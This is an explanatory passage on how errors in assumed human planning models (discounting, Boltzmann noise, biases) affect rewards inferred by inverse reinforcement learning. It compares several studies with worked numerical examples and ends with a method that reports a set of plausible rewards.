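No model of human planning will be perfect, and even a small error in the model can make the inferred reward very wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that, for any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, one can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose reward is very far from the inferred one.

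In their example, the person picks a number between 0 and 1, and higher numbers normally indicate a higher reward parameter. The person picks 1, so the observer infers a parameter near 1. But if this person's parameter is near 0, they greatly overvalue a tiny interval that happens to surround the number the observer saw. The interval is so small that the observer's model is almost right overall, yet the inferred parameter is as wrong as it can be. Hong and colleagues think such a coincidence is unlikely in practice.

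They also prove an upper bound on the error in the inferred reward, under two assumptions. A single reward must fit the data best, and the choice probabilities must be strongly log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of each probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most 2/c times the model error, which is the average evidence per choice, in nats, for the real policy over the assumed one.

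In the example with rewards of 4 and 8, if the observer assumes k = 0.5 instead of 1, the model error is 0.07 nats and the inferred large reward is 6.8 instead of 8. If the observer assumes no discounting, the model error is 4.9 nats and the inferred large reward is 3.6. Leaving out the agent's discounting is too large an error for the reassuring theorem to give much protection.

For an agent with the wrong exponential discount factor δ, Hong and colleagues also bound the model error by a multiple of the error in δ. This bound can be far too loose to be useful. With five actions, rewards of at most 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it is 500 nats.

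Their experiments give better evidence that moderate errors in the assumed planner are often tolerable. In small grids and in a game where the player lands a spacecraft, the error in the inferred reward fell as the assumed planner approached the real one. One test used a policy trained to imitate ten people, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. But each experiment inferred only one number, the value of a goal or the position of the landing pad. Log-concavity can also fail in simple cases, such as a three-by-three grid where going up is best when the unknown reward is low or high, but not in between.

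### When any reward is possible

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which wrong planners still lead to the right best actions when every reward function is allowed. A model that assumes perfect planning tolerates no error, but a Boltzmann model finds the right best actions whenever the real agent gives them the highest probability in every state. An agent with k = 0.4 satisfies this condition in the choice between 4 and 8, since it takes the large reward 61 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes no discounting infers that the large reward is worth 0.22 more, so the order is right but the gap is much too small. The agent with k = 1 violates the condition, so the observer gets the order wrong.

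If the observer needs the correct ranking of all policies, the only harmless error in the Boltzmann model is a wrong α, because it rescales every reward equally. If the observer has already fixed the unit of reward, a wrong α is no longer harmless. Suppose the observer knows that k = 1 and that the small reward is worth 4, but assumes α = 0.5 instead of 2. The inferred large reward is then 2 instead of 8.

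Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error in an inferred reward on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. They prove that if the discount factor δ or the transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, the error in the reward is no longer guaranteed to be below 0.5.

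A small error in δ can matter when large rewards nearly cancel. Suppose an agent with δ = 0.90 gets 900 for entering a room and −1,000 for its next step, whatever it does there. Since 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0, the agent is indifferent to entering. An observer who assumes δ = 0.91 can explain this indifference with rewards of 910 and −1,000. A machine that uses those rewards with the correct δ will value entering at 10 and give up other rewards to do it. The mistake equals the error in δ times 1,000, so it grows with the size of the rewards that cancel.

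Hong and colleagues limit the size of rewards and assume that only one reward fits best, which rules out much of this trouble. Skalse and Abate object that several rewards usually fit equally well, and that the distance between reward functions is a poor measure of error because two rewards can be very close and still rank all policies in opposite orders. But their own measure ignores the strength of preferences, so confusing two very faint, opposite preferences counts as the largest possible error. This partly explains their finding that a tiny error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking, since agents with faint preferences all choose almost at random, and opposite preferences can therefore produce nearly the same policy.

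They accept that restricting the possible rewards might weaken their conclusions. For example, if only one move in the task has a reward, a wrong δ does not change which policies are best. But the observer must then be sure that the real reward meets the restriction.

### When a bias reveals more

A biased agent can reveal more about its preferences than a perfect one. Alice's detour into the doughnut shop showed that she valued the café 1.6 to 2 times as much as the doughnuts. If she had planned perfectly and walked to the café, the observer would have learned only that she valued it enough to justify the walk.

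*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested this idea on simulated agents with various biases, including short lookahead, hyperbolic discounting and optimism. In small random environments, every type of bias except one modelled on loss aversion had some setting at which an observer that knew the bias learned more about the reward from the biased agent than from a perfect planner.

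In one driving example, a car has to merge into traffic, and the observer considers four possible rewards, which differ in how much the driver cares about speed and other things. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four, so the observer learns almost nothing and typically gives the true reward a probability of 0.25. A driver who plans only three steps ahead merges normally under some rewards but leaves the road to overtake when speed matters enough, so the typical probability of the true reward rises to 0.50.

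This benefit depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues treated biased agents as merely noisy, the inferred reward was often worse than the observer's initial guess. Assuming the right type of bias usually helped a lot, even if the assumed strength was wrong, and so did modelling a short lookahead as a low discount factor or the reverse. The ridge table has the same pattern, since every hyperbolic row gives the large reward the higher value.

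These results seem more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's, but the studies allow different rewards and measure error differently.

| Study | Possible rewards | Measure of error | Effect of a nearly correct planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | limited in size, with one best fit | average distance between parameters | limited error, if log-concavity holds |
| Skalse and Abate | any | worst case, by ranking of policies | possibly a large error |
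| Chan and colleagues | a short list | average probability given to the true reward | usually much better than assuming only noise |

The experiments are therefore somewhat reassuring for an observer with a short, trustworthy list of possible rewards, but an observer who allows any reward has a guarantee only if they know δ and the transitions exactly. Chan and colleagues tested only simulated agents with one bias at a time, so it remains unclear how much people's mixed biases would reveal about their rewards.

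### Reporting a set of rewards

If the checks fail, the observer can report every reward that remains plausible instead of a single estimate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to do this without modelling each person's planner. The observer sets a limit on how far each person's behaviour could fall short of the best possible total reward, and keeps only the rewards under which everyone is within their limit. Each limit is a linear constraint, so standard software can search the set efficiently when the task is small.

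In the choice between the two rewards, suppose the small one is worth 4 and the observer judges behaviour without discounting. The impatient agent takes the small reward 69 per cent of the time, and the observer assumes this behaviour loses at most 3 on average. The large reward must then be worth at most 8.35, because 0.69 × 4.35 = 3. Suppose another person with the same preferences takes the large reward 90 per cent of the time, and the observer assumes this behaviour loses at most 0.5 on average. The large reward must then be worth at least 3.44. The set of possible values runs from 3.44 to 8.35 and contains the true value of 8.

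If the limits are correct, the method never excludes the true reward, and adding people can shrink the set of remaining rewards but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues give two conditions under which the truly best policy is close to best under every remaining reward. The first is that some mixture of the observed people behaves almost optimally and has a tight limit. The second is that, for every reward that would make the best policy look clearly bad, the data include someone whose behaviour rules that reward out, even if nobody is nearly optimal.

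They tested the second condition on a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each simulated person knew only one. From each set they selected the reward that best separated these people from a much worse policy. As the number of people rose from 1 to 20, the best policy's shortfall under the selected reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard method that assumes noisy but otherwise competent planning, the shortfall hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550.

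The guarantees are not enough to identify the true reward. A reward that gives every outcome the same value always stays in the set, because every choice is equally good under it. In the example, the large reward could be worth exactly 4. The limits are also assumptions about the planner, although each is only one number. If the observer had assumed that the impatient agent loses at most 1, the set would have excluded the true value, because the agent actually loses 2.76. When the right limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and gradually tightening them while checking the results.

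Even a wide set can be enough for a decision. If the observer has to choose one of the two rewards for the agent, with no delay, choosing the large one could leave the agent at most 0.56 worse off or as much as 4.35 better off.
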